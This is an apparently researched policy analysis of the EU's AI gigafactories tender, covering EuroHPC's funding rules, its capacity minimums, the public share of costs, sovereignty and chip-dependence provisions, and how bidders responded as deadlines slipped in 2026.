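Four months before the gigafactory announcement, Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) argued that EU policy concentrated on hardware and ignored shortages of other things an AI company needs to earn money from a model. American developers could sell through large technology companies' business software, search engines and advertising systems, and they had the backing of big cloud providers and plentiful private capital. A European start-up using public chips would still have relied on an American company to reach customers.

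Later evidence has weakened some of Bruegel's reasoning. It expected owners to write off new AI chips within a year, but rental prices for the H100 rose when the chip was more than three years old. Its projection that training a single model would cost $60 billion by 2030 also looks much too high, since a training run large enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models costs a few hundred million dollars at most. Bruegel also doubted that even a successful start-up like OpenAI could earn enough on its own, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since increased their revenue and funding so fast that their computing power is growing faster than the world's, according to Epoch AI.

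The evidence for the argument about capital and customers is stronger. Kyosovska reports that between 2023 and mid-2025, American start-ups received 66% of the world's venture capital for AI and European ones 12%. OpenAI and Anthropic could lose money for years because investors covered their losses. China's example shows that finding customers is a separate problem from developing the technology. Its six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, although their models are nearly as good.

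Draghi considers scattered demand the main obstacle to data centres in Europe. Investors want long contracts before they build, and in the United States cloud companies and AI laboratories sign them. European companies tend to buy computing power one year at a time because they don't know how fast they will adopt AI. Draghi wants large companies to combine their orders, as ASML, Capgemini, Amadeus and others have done by promising to buy capacity from Mistral for several years. The gigafactory tender uses public money for a similar purpose, so it addresses one cause of the gap, although a contract with public bodies doesn't create a commercial market.

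The main energy problem is delay, because electricity is only a small part of the cost of owning and running a data centre. According to Draghi, a data centre takes 24 months to build in the United States and 42 in Germany, mostly because permits and grid connections take longer there. The economist Bertin Martens said in 2025 that building a gigafactory might take one or two years but that supplying it with a gigawatt of power would take much longer (reported in Newsio 2025). Public purchases of computing hours do not shorten that wait.

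The evidence on regulation is more mixed. Bruegel cites several studies that found the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, reduced investment in consumer online services, and notes that Meta held back its most advanced models from Europe at the Irish regulator's request. These harms are real, but they explain little of why Europe has so few developers, since American companies that sell in Europe face the same rules and Mistral has grown under them. Europe is more clearly at a disadvantage in talent, because most of the world's top AI researchers work in the United States. Good computers might attract some to Europe, but probably not without well-funded companies to employ them.

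### Doubling the budget

Doubling the European sum, as Campbell suggests, would make little difference to Europe's share of the world's capacity. At 2026 prices, another €20 billion would buy about 200,000 chips, enough for four more centres of roughly 50,000 chips each. These centres could be useful, but on the assumptions of the earlier table, their chips would make up only 0.3% to 0.5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2028.

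Others want far more than a doubling. In September 2026 a group that included Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, a former vice-president of the Commission, called for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, describes this as building three times what exists today while the global total keeps rising. That greatly understates the increase needed. A 15% share of the roughly 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts worldwide by 2031 would be 55 gigawatts, nearly 28 times what Europe is likely to have at the end of 2026.

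Europe would need about 35 gigawatts more than the group expects it to have under current plans. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would cost more than $1 trillion (about €900 billion). Governments could not pay for that, and Europe 2031 does not expect them to. In its more hopeful scenario, Europe attracts American AI companies to build there and uses its position in the supply chain to obtain more chips. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines for advanced chips, is the best example of that position. The 15% would therefore largely be capacity located in Europe, and American companies would still control much of it.

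The case for extra computing capacity is mainly political. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with a large share of the world's compute. AI World reports that in June 2026 the US government pushed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most capable models, so the risk of being cut off is no longer hypothetical. But a data centre can't run a model that its developer has withdrawn. Extra capacity would protect European users only if they had other models to run, such as Mistral's or open ones, or if American companies had invested so much in Europe that Washington was reluctant to harm them.

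If the aim is only to increase capacity in Europe, faster permits may do more than a larger fund. The Centre for Future Generations proposes "special compute zones" where companies could get approval quickly, which would attract private investment without much public spending. The evidence on delays supports this proposal. But the zones would not determine who gets to use the chips, and American cloud companies would probably be the first to apply.

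### Aiming for something other than parity

Bruegel proposed in 2024 that Europe instead prosper "below the tech frontier". European companies would adapt existing models to particular industries, which needs far less computing power, and the economy would benefit from using AI even if the best models came from elsewhere. CSDS, a research centre in Brussels, also sees Europe's advantage in applications for particular sectors (CSDS 2026). Draghi cites a European Central Bank projection that rapid AI adoption would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which has been close to zero in Europe since 2022. That would be worth much more than the gigafactories cost, and Europe could get most of that gain with rented chips and foreign models.

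This strategy leaves Europe exposed if it loses access to foreign models. To reduce that risk, *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) recommends "strategic indispensability", which means making Europe hard to replace rather than trying to control every part of the AI supply chain. Europe already has one such position with ASML. The gigafactories would not create another, since any country with enough money and electricity can host Nvidia's chips.

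Draghi would keep only the most sensitive uses under European control and let American companies supply most of the rest from data centres in Europe. On that view, the EU needs enough capacity for work such as health records, defence and public administration, and its share of world capacity matters much less. A few hundred thousand chips could provide much of what it needs. One gigafactory could also train a strong model, which would give Europe its own model to fall back on.

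ECFR proposes leaving the data centres to private investors and building a market for computing power. A European exchange would publish a daily rental price for each type of chip, which banks could use to estimate a new data centre's earnings. The EU could require the gigafactories to sell some of their computing hours on it. This would address the financing difficulty Draghi describes and cost little. But a price helps lenders only if enough people trade at it, and chips lose value too unpredictably for 15-year contracts like those that finance wind farms. ECFR suggests shorter contracts and a separate price for each generation of chips. It also suggests attracting the first traders with guarantees from the European Investment Bank, which has not agreed to provide them.

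## What the legal and tender documents commit to

ECFR would leave the data centres to private investors, and the EU's rules already leave most of the cost and risk with private companies. The main law is the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a January regulation that limits what EuroHPC can pay towards a gigafactory. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), which accompanied the call of 30 July, set the conditions for bidders. The critics in Politico spoke before the specifications existed, and several of their questions now have written answers.

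### Two forms of support

The regulation lets the EU support a gigafactory in one of two ways. It can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, in which case EuroHPC owns that part of the machine for at least five years. Or it can promise in advance to buy time on the processors, worth up to the same 17%. One or more participating countries must at least match the EU's money. The consortium pays for everything else, including all running costs.

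EuroHPC JU at first meant to let each bidder choose between a contribution to construction and a commitment to purchases. In answers published before the call, it explained that the contribution would arrive up front, while the purchases would be spread over about five years. To make the two options equally attractive, it would raise the total value of the purchases to allow for the project's cost of capital.

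The July tender offers only the purchase, and the 17% cap applies to the sum the EU pays out, so the owners lose value by waiting for their money. At 8% interest, a euro paid in equal quarterly instalments over five years is worth about 82 cents on the day the centre opens. The purchase is safer for taxpayers than a grant because no public money goes into a building that might never work, but the public owns no chips if the consortium fails.

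### From signature to payment

Bidders state a price per chip-hour for each type of chip and for two levels of service. The first, which EuroHPC calls Layer 2, is a managed platform where developers build, train and run their own models. The second, Layer 3, offers ready-made models and tools to public offices and small companies that have no AI specialists.

EuroHPC then ranks the bids, but a bid can win only if the country that would host the centre has made a firm commitment to pay its share. Eighteen countries are part of the joint purchase, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*. Renda and Kyosovska wanted the centres near AI companies or cheap, clean power, but under this rule even a well-placed site loses if its government hasn't committed the money.

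A winner signs a six-and-a-half-year framework contract and a first specific contract that fixes the services and the budget. It then has up to 18 months to install the first chips and pass a technical audit. Payments start only after the audit and run for five years. According to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of preliminary slides from June, the owner can claim money at the end of each quarter for the services delivered in that quarter. A late or faulty centre would receive no public payments until it passed the audit, which is a reasonable answer to the fear that the EU would pay for idle buildings.

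Prices for the first phase are agreed in advance. For later contracts, the specifications adjust the price per unit of performance with a formula:

new price = old price × (0.2 + 0.8 × change in producer prices × change in chip rental prices)

The formula passes on most, but not all, of a fall in rental prices. If rental prices fell by 40% and producer prices stayed the same, the public would pay 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% of the old price, while customers elsewhere would pay 60%.

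The regulation also determines who can use the EU's hours, which are free for public bodies, for companies' work in certain EU research programmes, and for the "private innovation activities" of small and growing companies. The owners hope to sell to some of these same users, so the free hours will take away some of the owners' paying business. Every January, the hosting company must send EuroHPC an audit report and data on the use of the EU's hours. The data will show demand for free computing but not how many users would pay for it.

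### Seven centres in two sizes

The tender has two lots, for up to four medium-sized and three large centres. Each centre expands in a second phase.

| | Medium (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of centres | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Minimum in phase 1, H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum after phase 2, H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money per centre, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
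| EU money per centre, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion |
| Minimum power after phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

Summaries of the tender, including the one by the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, give these minimums as numbers of chips, but the specifications set them in H100-equivalents. EuroHPC's conversion table rates a GB300 as 4.55 H100s and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin as 7.26. A large centre could meet the final minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents with about 22,000 GB300s or 14,000 Vera Rubins.

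This is much less than von der Leyen promised in February 2025. She wanted 100,000 chips for each centre. If those were Nvidia GB200s, which were among the newest chips then, they would count as 344,000 H100s in EuroHPC's table. In December 2025 MEPs still wanted the law to define a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 advanced processors, according to the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). The Council, which only had to consult them, left the number out of its definition. EuroHPC instead used the figure in the law's preamble, which is three to four times the capacity of the best AI Factory. It applied this to Germany's JUPITER, which has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and arrived at 75,000 and 100,000.

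The conversion table also overrates new chips for most training, because it gives 60% of the weight to calculations at 8-bit precision or lower, which are better suited to inference. At the 16-bit precision common in training, a GB300 matches about two and a half H100s. The 22,000 GB300s would therefore match 55,000 H100s, and a training run of 10^26 operations would take 53 days instead of 29.

The minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.2% to 0.3% of the world's projected capacity at the end of 2028. The earlier estimate for the second phase was higher, at 0.9% to 1.4%, because it assumed 600,000 of that year's newest chips. The minimum would also add only a quarter to two-fifths to the capacity Europe probably has at the end of 2026. The Commission's talk of doubling the total is therefore correct only if it counts public machines alone or if the centres are well above the minimum.

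Bidders have reasons to build more than the minimum. A large centre earns extra points for up to 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the chip count makes up 12.5% of the final score. The power requirement also favours larger centres, since 150 megawatts would run nearly 80,000 GB300s, although a bidder can justify a lower figure. But the commitments themselves will do little to reassure critics like Campbell, who thought the plan too small. In the first phase, a medium-sized centre does not have to be bigger than JUPITER. No centre has to reach the scale that the EU calls a gigafactory until the second phase, which has no secure funding.

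For consortia with several sites, the minimum for a single site is even lower. A group like AION's could enter the large category with 75,000 H100-equivalents in one place and the rest elsewhere. The 75,000 equal about 16,500 GB300s, which would use roughly 31 megawatts. AION's planned first stage of 100 megawatts would be enough if most of it were on one site.

### One billion euros firm and four billion conditional

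For the first phase, the EU offers €1 billion (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million), the only sum to which the contracts would legally commit it. The second phase could add €4 billion (4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million), but only after 2027 and once governments have agreed on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, set up a successor to EuroHPC and released the money. Countries would match both sums, for a total of €2 billion in reasonably secure public money and €8 billion in possible money.

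The Council of the EU's text sets €4.12 billion as the ceiling for the EU's whole contribution to EuroHPC, which includes supercomputers, AI Factories, quantum research and administration as well as gigafactories. About a quarter of that is firmly committed to gigafactories, though Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* counted all of it as gigafactory money.

Even the €1 billion is a maximum. For each centre, the EU pays the fixed sum or 17% of the equipment cost, whichever is lower. At the GB300 price used earlier (about €76,000 per chip), a large centre of minimum size would spend roughly €665 million on equipment in the first phase, so the EU would buy €113 million worth of hours instead of €200 million. If all seven centres started at the minimum, the EU would pay about €620 million. To receive the full sum over both phases, a large centre would have to buy €5.9 billion of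 equipment, or about 78,000 GB300s. That many chips would use almost exactly the required 150 megawatts, which suggests EuroHPC planned its full budget around centres several times the minimum size.

Bidders must submit a binding plan for the second phase, but their 12 months to expand begin only when the new EU money is available. If governments cut that money, Europe could end up with seven medium-to-large AI centres called gigafactories. But the phasing limits how much money the EU could lose on a mistake, because it can see how the first chips are used before it pays for more.

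### The public share of the total cost

In November 2025, Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* described the €20 billion plan as 17% EU money, 17% national money and 66% private money. The percentages are right but apply only to computing equipment. EuroHPC counts processors, storage, networks, racks with their own cooling, and the necessary software as computing equipment, but not the building, site preparation, general utilities or running costs.

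The public share of any wider total is 34% times the equipment's share of that total. The table shows this calculation for one GB300, using the prices and running costs from the earlier example.

| What the total includes | Total per chip | Maximum public share | Of which EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $87,000 | 34% | 17% |
| Equipment and building | $113,000 | 26% | 13% |
| Equipment, building and five years of running costs | $141,000 | 21% | 10% |

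The true shares may be slightly higher, because the $87,000 leaves out storage and some of the networking that EuroHPC would count. Interest on the owners' loans would lower them. Overall, the public would cover about a quarter of the construction cost, or a fifth of the cost of building a centre and running it for five years.

The Commission's headline figures are more optimistic. EuroHPC JU expects the tender to unlock more than €20 billion of private investment. Adding €10 billion of public money gives the €30 billion in the news reports. But for the public to pay €10 billion under the cap, the centres would have to spend €29.4 billion on equipment, leaving only about €0.6 billion of the €30 billion for seven sets of buildings. If the total is €30 billion and equipment makes up the same share as in the example, public purchases could reach about €7.8 billion.

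This money is also only partly a subsidy, because the public receives computing hours in return. If the public pays a normal market price, the owners benefit mainly from having a customer committed for five years, which makes it easier for them to borrow.

### If other customers do not come

The centre in the earlier example, with 40,000 GB300s, costs about $1.2 billion a year to own and run. At the cap, public bodies would spend about $1.2 billion there over five years under this promise, or $240 million a year. The owners would have to earn the other $980 million a year from other customers. At the rental price of $5.45 an hour, they would have to sell those customers 51% of the centre's hours to break even. If only half of those customers came, the owners would lose nearly $500 million a year.

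Shareholders would lose money first, followed by the banks. Some of these shareholders and lenders may be public institutions. Bidders can include expected support from the European Investment Bank group in their financial plans, and the French state owns all of EDF and part of Orange, two of AION's founders. Taxpayers could therefore lose money as lenders and shareholders, even though the contract protects them as customers.

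The EU and the host country would also bear a smaller risk on the computing hours they buy themselves. In the first phase, they would buy up to €80 million of hours a year from a large centre. If rental prices fell by 40%, €80 million of hours would be available elsewhere for €48 million, but they would still have to pay the agreed price. They might also buy hours that nobody uses, though they could resell those under the terms in the June slides.

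The tender thus partly answers Lagodinsky. It guarantees one customer, and bidders must find the rest. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* notes that bidders must demonstrate "market traction and customer engagement", for example with letters of intent. Hess and Sieker had asked for this kind of evidence. Independent financial experts will check the bidders' plans, and EuroHPC will reject any bid that scores below 15 out of 25 for its business model and market strategy.

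Above that threshold, however, the business model makes up only 5% of the final score, compared with 12.5% for the number of chips and 25% for the price of the public hours. A consortium with modest but well-documented demand could lose to one that promises more chips and a lower price. The rest of the financial assessment, worth another 15%, makes that outcome less likely but still possible.

### Training and inference

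The specifications' rules on capacity and services do not require the centres to divide their capacity equally between training and inference, although some accounts of the plan mention such a rule. An equal division would fit badly with an industry estimate that 30% of the capacity would go to training and 70% to inference. The specifications do set an equal split between two layers of service, Layer 2 and Layer 3, but only for the hours the public buys in medium-sized centres. In large centres, 60% of the hours the public buys go to Layer 2 and 40% to Layer 3.

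The layers match training and inference only loosely. Layer 3 is almost entirely for running finished models, while developers can use Layer 2 for both training and inference. If all of Layer 3 is inference, then inference would make up 70% of the public hours, matching the industry's share, once users spent 40% of their Layer 2 time on it in a medium-sized centre, or half in a large one. Public buyers can also shift the mix by up to 10% in the first contract and change it freely in later ones. The owners can divide the rest of their capacity between training and inference according to demand.

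A better-founded worry is whether anyone will be able to train a large model there. The owners must offer the public a single undivided block of chips for very heavy jobs, but only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. The regulation allows the EU to hold a competition for European projects that develop open frontier models and give the winners its hours free of charge. If a large centre drew the full €400 million of public money in the first phase, that would buy about 84 million GB300 hours over five years at the market price, enough for three training runs of 10^26 operations if the buyers used the hours for nothing else. But a centre just large enough to qualify for that sum would have about 15,500 GB300s, and each run would occupy all of them for two and a half months, which its other customers are unlikely to agree to.

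### European control and foreign tenants

One concern behind Regnier's promise of sovereign compute is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Europe. The tender requires each consortium to have a coordinator that is based in the EU and effectively controlled by Europeans. It defines control to include vetoes and financial or commercial dependence as well as shares. Qualified staff of the coordinator or the host must run the core systems from within the EU, and the operating data must stay there.

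A public body oversees every centre. It has one representative from the Commission and one from each national authority that contributes money. Sensitive contracts with foreign users, changes of ownership and any significant change of purpose need its approval. These guarantees are stronger than those in an ordinary cloud contract with a hospital or a ministry.

The tender's rules on sovereignty and on keeping data in the EU don't cover the whole of a gigafactory. Hyperscalers and other global companies can be anchor customers, and they may keep control over the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it. Those services are exempt from both sets of rules, though their end users must still be screened. The sovereignty rules set no limit on how much of a gigafactory such a customer may rent.

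Regnier's promise would therefore hold for a ministry that uses the public hours, but a company that rented from an American cloud provider in the same building might get no more protection than it has today. The exemption exists because customers are scarce. The specifications say that such providers can support a centre's "commercial viability", particularly in the first phase, and ask owners to widen their customer base over time. In effect, the tender addresses the shortage of customers, the first criticism in Politico's article, in a way that weakens the Commission's answer to the last one.

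Some of the plan's supporters had warned against this. In a letter of 2 March 2026, the European AI Forum, an alliance of national AI associations, fully backed the gigafactories but wanted their capacity reserved for European users, with priority for start-ups, small companies and research institutes (EAIF, 2026). The Forum thought it inconsistent to give publicly funded computing to the hyperscalers whose dominance the plan was meant to counter. Under its proposal, non-European users would have needed prior approval and a demonstrable European interest. EuroHPC reserved the public hours for users in the EU and associated countries, but not the much larger share that the owners sell.

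The Forum also asked for more flexible national financing, because many countries had already settled their 2026 budgets. It got most of what it asked for. Several countries can now share the national contribution to one centre, and EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for medium-sized centres so that governments could complete their budgets.

Under the tender, each centre is expected to be running a European-controlled set of cloud and AI programs by the fourth year after it opens, with as much open-source code as possible. A centre that opens in late 2028 might not do so until 2032, when the first five-year purchase would have only about a year left. Bidders earn points for their plans to do this, but they could make up for a weak plan elsewhere in the evaluation. The software provision is still the tender's most concrete measure for reducing dependence on foreign technology.

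### Dependence on Nvidia

The rules for hardware are much weaker. Bidders are "encouraged to consider" European chips by the second phase and may propose them if they judge the chips mature and competitive. This falls short of the testing ground for European technology that France wanted. Digital Watch reports that countries including Poland, Austria and Lithuania also supported using the centres to make Europe more resilient.

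EuroHPC's conversion table suggests which chips it expects bidders to buy. Of the 11 products listed, eight are from Nvidia, two from AMD and one from Google. None is from Qualcomm or a European company, though bidders can use other chips if they calculate a score for them. The table also shows a real alternative to Nvidia, though not to US suppliers. AMD's MI455X scores 6.80, only 6% below Nvidia's Vera Rubin. However, these scores come from the manufacturers' specifications and do not account for the work of moving a customer's programs away from CUDA.

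*Open standards for Europe's AI Gigafactories* (March 2026), an open letter from Adra, the European association for AI, data and robotics, asked the Commission to assess whether a bidder relied on one foreign supplier for most of its critical components. The tender does assess dependence on one vendor under "supply chain security", but that whole criterion makes up only 1.6% of the final score. A broader criterion covering European technology and strategic autonomy adds 6%. Price is worth 25%, so a consortium has little reason to accept a more expensive mix of suppliers.

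The regulation leaves another gap in how consortia choose suppliers. A consortium with no technology supplier among its members must use fair and open criteria that address supply-chain security. If a chip company joins the consortium, only stricter safeguards against conflicts of interest apply instead. The regulation also lets EuroHPC negotiate joint contracts for processors that all the centres could use. This could give European buyers more bargaining power, but the large joint orders could still go to Nvidia.

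The Commission's letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm may protect Europe against a chip shortage, but they do not reduce its dependence on American suppliers. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, from CDE Almería, the European documentation centre at the University of Almería, describes the letters as a follow-up to the EU–US trade deal. In the August 2025 joint statement on that deal, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres, which is more than the entire investment the Commission expects from the tender.

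According to the June slides, a consortium that buys processors from the United States must guarantee compliance with any restrictions the US government places on their use. The final specifications also award points for compliance with export controls. A gigafactory is thus supposed to be immune to foreign laws granting access to its data while obeying foreign rules about its chips. The two conditions are compatible as long as the American rules exclude only users whom the EU would also refuse. If the American rules went further, the European owner would have to comply or risk losing its supply of chips.

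This is close to what the 18 MEPs asked about. On 23 March 2026 the Commission gave a written answer to parliamentary question E-000349/2026, about Europe's reliance on other countries, but it is unclear whether the 18 had asked that question. In the answer, Virkkunen (2026) pointed to a planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which would help public bodies buy secure European services and aim to triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2030. The law could increase demand for European cloud companies, but they would still need processors, and tripling capacity would probably mean buying far more of them from the same few American suppliers.

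## How companies responded to the call for bids

A company that bids for a gigafactory risks its own money on future customers, so its actions are better evidence about the business case than the opinions in Politico's article. By 5 December 2026, some companies had set conditions or lost partners, while others had joined new consortia or were building without EU money. No deadline for offers had yet passed.

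### What it takes to make an offer

The expressions of interest submitted in 2025 were non-binding and required little more than the time to write them, so a company could sensibly send one even if it saw only a one-in-ten chance of making money from a gigafactory.

An offer under the tender takes far more work than an expression of interest. EuroHPC JU estimates that a centre will cost at least €4–5 billion. It asks bidders to document their control of the land, the state of their planning permits, soil studies, agreements with the grid operator and three separate fibre routes into the site. In its preliminary slides from June, EuroHPC JU also required an average turnover above €200 million and recent experience of running an AI centre of at least 5 megawatts. In answers published before the call, it warned that a winner who failed to complete the funded phases would probably face penalties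 or lose the contract. Some companies that could send an expression of interest could never have met these conditions, so part of any fall in numbers reflects an inability to bid rather than a lack of interest.

Companies can also want to build a centre without wanting to rent one. The German construction group Hochtief is building a 36-megawatt data centre in Berlin for the operator NTT, and its chief executive, Juan Santamaría, sees strong and lasting demand for data centre capacity in Germany, according to onvista's *Hochtief baut Berliner Rechenzentrum für Millionen* (2026). He has good reason to, since Hochtief won €16.8 billion of data centre orders in 2025. But Hochtief earns its fee from NTT whether or not anyone rents the finished space. Suppliers of chips, electricity and cooling that join a gigafactory consortium can similarly profit from the construction even if the centre later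 loses money, unless they also own a large share of it.

### From about 70 companies to about ten groups

About 70 companies had shown interest, but by June 2026 only about ten groups remained, with at most one bid per country, according to Clubic and The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. Both accounts appear to be based on one Bloomberg article, *EU's AI Data Center Plans Stumble Due to Delays, Funding Issues* by Kyriasoglou, Volpicelli and Hernanz Lizarraga. Some of Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the talks were private, but the Polish digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, spoke on the record.

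The Commission received 76 proposals in 2025, some from companies that had tried to work together. In Germany, SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Siemens, Ionos and the Schwarz Group had planned a joint application but could not agree on a concept, according to heise online's *Selection process for AI gigafactories*. Telekom, Ionos and Schwarz then prepared competing bids, though Murray noted in *German firms to submit competing EU bids for AI gigafactory, newspaper reports* that they might still join forces later. By December 2025 Telekom and Schwarz were discussing a joint bid, w.media's *Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Group contemplating a joint “AI gigafactory”?* (2025) reported. Each such merger reduces the number of bids without any company losing interest. The Commission encouraged these mergers, as Virkkunen said in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*.

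The limit per country would have had a much bigger effect. The 76 proposals came from 16 member states, so one bid each would leave 16 at most. The need for national money reduces the number further. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain offered to help pay for a large centre, according to newmoney's Greek summary of reporting by the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt*. Agence Europe lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as offering to help pay for medium-sized ones. One bid from each of these countries would make ten, so the figure of "about ten" may reflect which governments had money as much as which companies were still interested.

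The limit may not have lasted. In October, Handelsblatt described three German groups as possible bidders, so either the final rules dropped the limit or the companies thought it would not stop them.

Ten offers would still be more than the seven contracts available, and about twice the four or five participants that Virkkunen says the Commission first expected. The drop undermines the Commission's claim that the 76 proposals prove demand, but it doesn't mean the tender will fail.

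The Next Web reported that at least two consortia were reconsidering whether to bid if the project became much smaller. At the time, the EU had enough money for only two of the five planned centres before 2028. The July tender spread €1 billion of firm funding over seven centres, an average of about €140 million each. More consortia therefore have a chance of winning, but each winner can count on less money. Nobody has named the consortia that were reconsidering, so it is impossible to tell whether they stayed in the competition.

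### Schwarz, Telekom and Hochtief

The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, had lost some of its enthusiasm by June because the tender was long and complicated, according to one anonymous person familiar with its business. The person did not report a withdrawal or cite a lack of customers, and in October newmoney still described Schwarz as considering a bid of its own. Schwarz was meanwhile building a data centre south of Berlin without waiting for EU subsidies, which suggests that it expects to use or sell the capacity.

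Telekom's chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, said the company would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand. This is the clearest public statement from a likely owner that it does not want to bear the risk of unused machines alone. It is also a bargaining position, because Telekom gains from every hour of computing the state promises to buy. The tender meets only part of his condition. In the earlier example of a centre with 40,000 GB300 chips, public purchases would cover about a fifth of the yearly cost, leaving industry to cover the rest.

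By October Telekom sounded more eager. Höttges told analysts that it was planning a gigafactory in detail, and Peter Lorenz, who runs the project, said Telekom needed it because its data centre in Munich was close to full despite planned extensions. Munich is presumably the site with at least 10,000 GPUs that Telekom and Nvidia had announced in 2025. If all of these were as fast as Nvidia's GB200, they would count as about 34,000 H100s on EuroHPC's scale, more than the first-phase minimum for a medium-sized gigafactory. In that case, customers would have nearly filled a centre of that size without EU help. This is better evidence of demand than proposals to build, though it comes from a prospective bidder that did not name its customers or disclose prices or contract lengths.

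In June 2025 Hochtief and the cloud company Ionos proposed a centre that would open in 2027 with more than 50,000 GPUs, according to Libre Mercado's *HOCHTIEF (ACS) e IONOS presentan solicitud para la creación de una megaplanta* (2025). In October 2026 Hochtief was preparing a bid and talking to Vodafone, according to Handelsblatt sources cited in dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bericht* (2026). In early December Handelsblatt reported that Vodafone and Ionos had left the planned consortium, citing three insiders, according to Presse Augsburg, which says that Hochtief, Vodafone and Ionos declined to comment.

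It is unclear when Ionos left. Handelsblatt reported in October that Hochtief and Ionos had split, so Ionos either left earlier than the December story implies or returned for a few weeks.

Losing Vodafone and Ionos matters because Hochtief knows how to build data centres, but the owner of a gigafactory also has to run the machines and sell computing time. Hochtief's network of data centres is small, and its site in Herne will start with only 2 megawatts. Without a telecoms or cloud company, it might not meet the experience requirements in the June slides, which also included at least €5 million of revenue from a varied group of customers. Vodafone and Ionos were the partners best placed to find customers, so their departure looks worse for the business case than a builder's would. But their reasons for leaving are not public, and they may have objected to the terms of this consortium rather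 than to gigafactories in general.

### Why the deadlines moved

EuroHPC first set one deadline for all bidders and has since changed it three times.

| When it changed | Large centres | Medium-sized centres | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 (opening) | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | |
| October | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 | No offers had arrived, according to unnamed sources |
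| 5 November | no change | 4 February 2027 | Governments needed time for their budgets |
| Late November | 30 December 2026 | no change | Bidders needed time to prepare |

The dates in the last two rows still stood on 5 December.

On 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) carried a report from the Spanish news agency Europa Press that no offers had arrived. This is very weak evidence about demand, because bidders in a large tender usually submit in the last few days. Chip prices and partners can still change, and an early offer brings no advantage. Having no offers in October would be normal whether consortia were still working on their bids or had all given up. The Spanish consortium had not submitted its bid either, although its government had approved a €719 million investment in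 July.

When EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium-sized centres, it discarded every draft and finished tender in the system for technical reasons and told bidders, including any who had submitted early, to start again. Clubic had made an even weaker version of the argument in June. It wrote that the tender had not received a single application, but at that point nobody could apply.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the delay was very regrettable, but that member states had asked for it so they could arrange their financing and contracts. She added that national parliaments had to decide within their own budget years, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

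Her explanation for the medium-sized centres is convincing because it fits the budget calendar. The rules that EuroHPC described before the call required governments to make their commitments firm six weeks before the deadline. For the original deadline, that meant 1 October, before most parliaments vote on the next year's budget. For the February deadline, it means 24 December, after most of them have voted.

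Virkkunen said on 9 November that bidding for the large gigafactories was still on course to close on 3 December. Less than a month later, EuroHPC extended the deadline to 30 December. El Derecho reports that the extension was meant to give bidders time to prepare their proposals, so this time the companies were not ready. They may have lacked a lender, a customer or just some paperwork, and the extension alone doesn't show how serious their problems were.

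The postponements also lost the plan some goodwill. Jan Kavalírek works on a bid by České Radiokomunikace (CRA), a Czech telecoms company building a data centre near Prague. In Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, he said that a strategic project needed predictability and clear rules, and that another unexpected delay did not look very professional.

### Missing money or missing customers

Applicants who spoke anonymously gave a less flattering explanation than Virkkunen's. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, cites a portal it calls Reporter, which had spoken to three participants in the application process. Their main concern was that very few companies wanted to rent computing power to train their own models, followed by uncertainty about public funding. Anonymous sources had named the same two problems to Kyriasoglou and colleagues in June. Some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets,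 so the second report only partly confirms the first.

Fakti.bg's version also repeats the error about an equal split between training and inference, and it wrongly leaves software out of the costs that count towards the public share. The complaint about training is still plausible, because it agrees with what Hess and Sieker found when they looked for European developers of very large models. Telekom's nearly full centre doesn't contradict it, because the complaint concerns only training and the centre could be serving any kind of customer.

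Virkkunen and the applicants mostly describe the same funding problem. A government that has not passed its budget can't promise bidders money. Standerski confirmed in June that the EU had earmarked funds for 2028 and 2030. The Commission's early wording added to the uncertainty. Lupa.cz and e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* both treat the original €20 billion as public money and tell Czech readers that the EU has halved its support, although the possible public contribution has grown.

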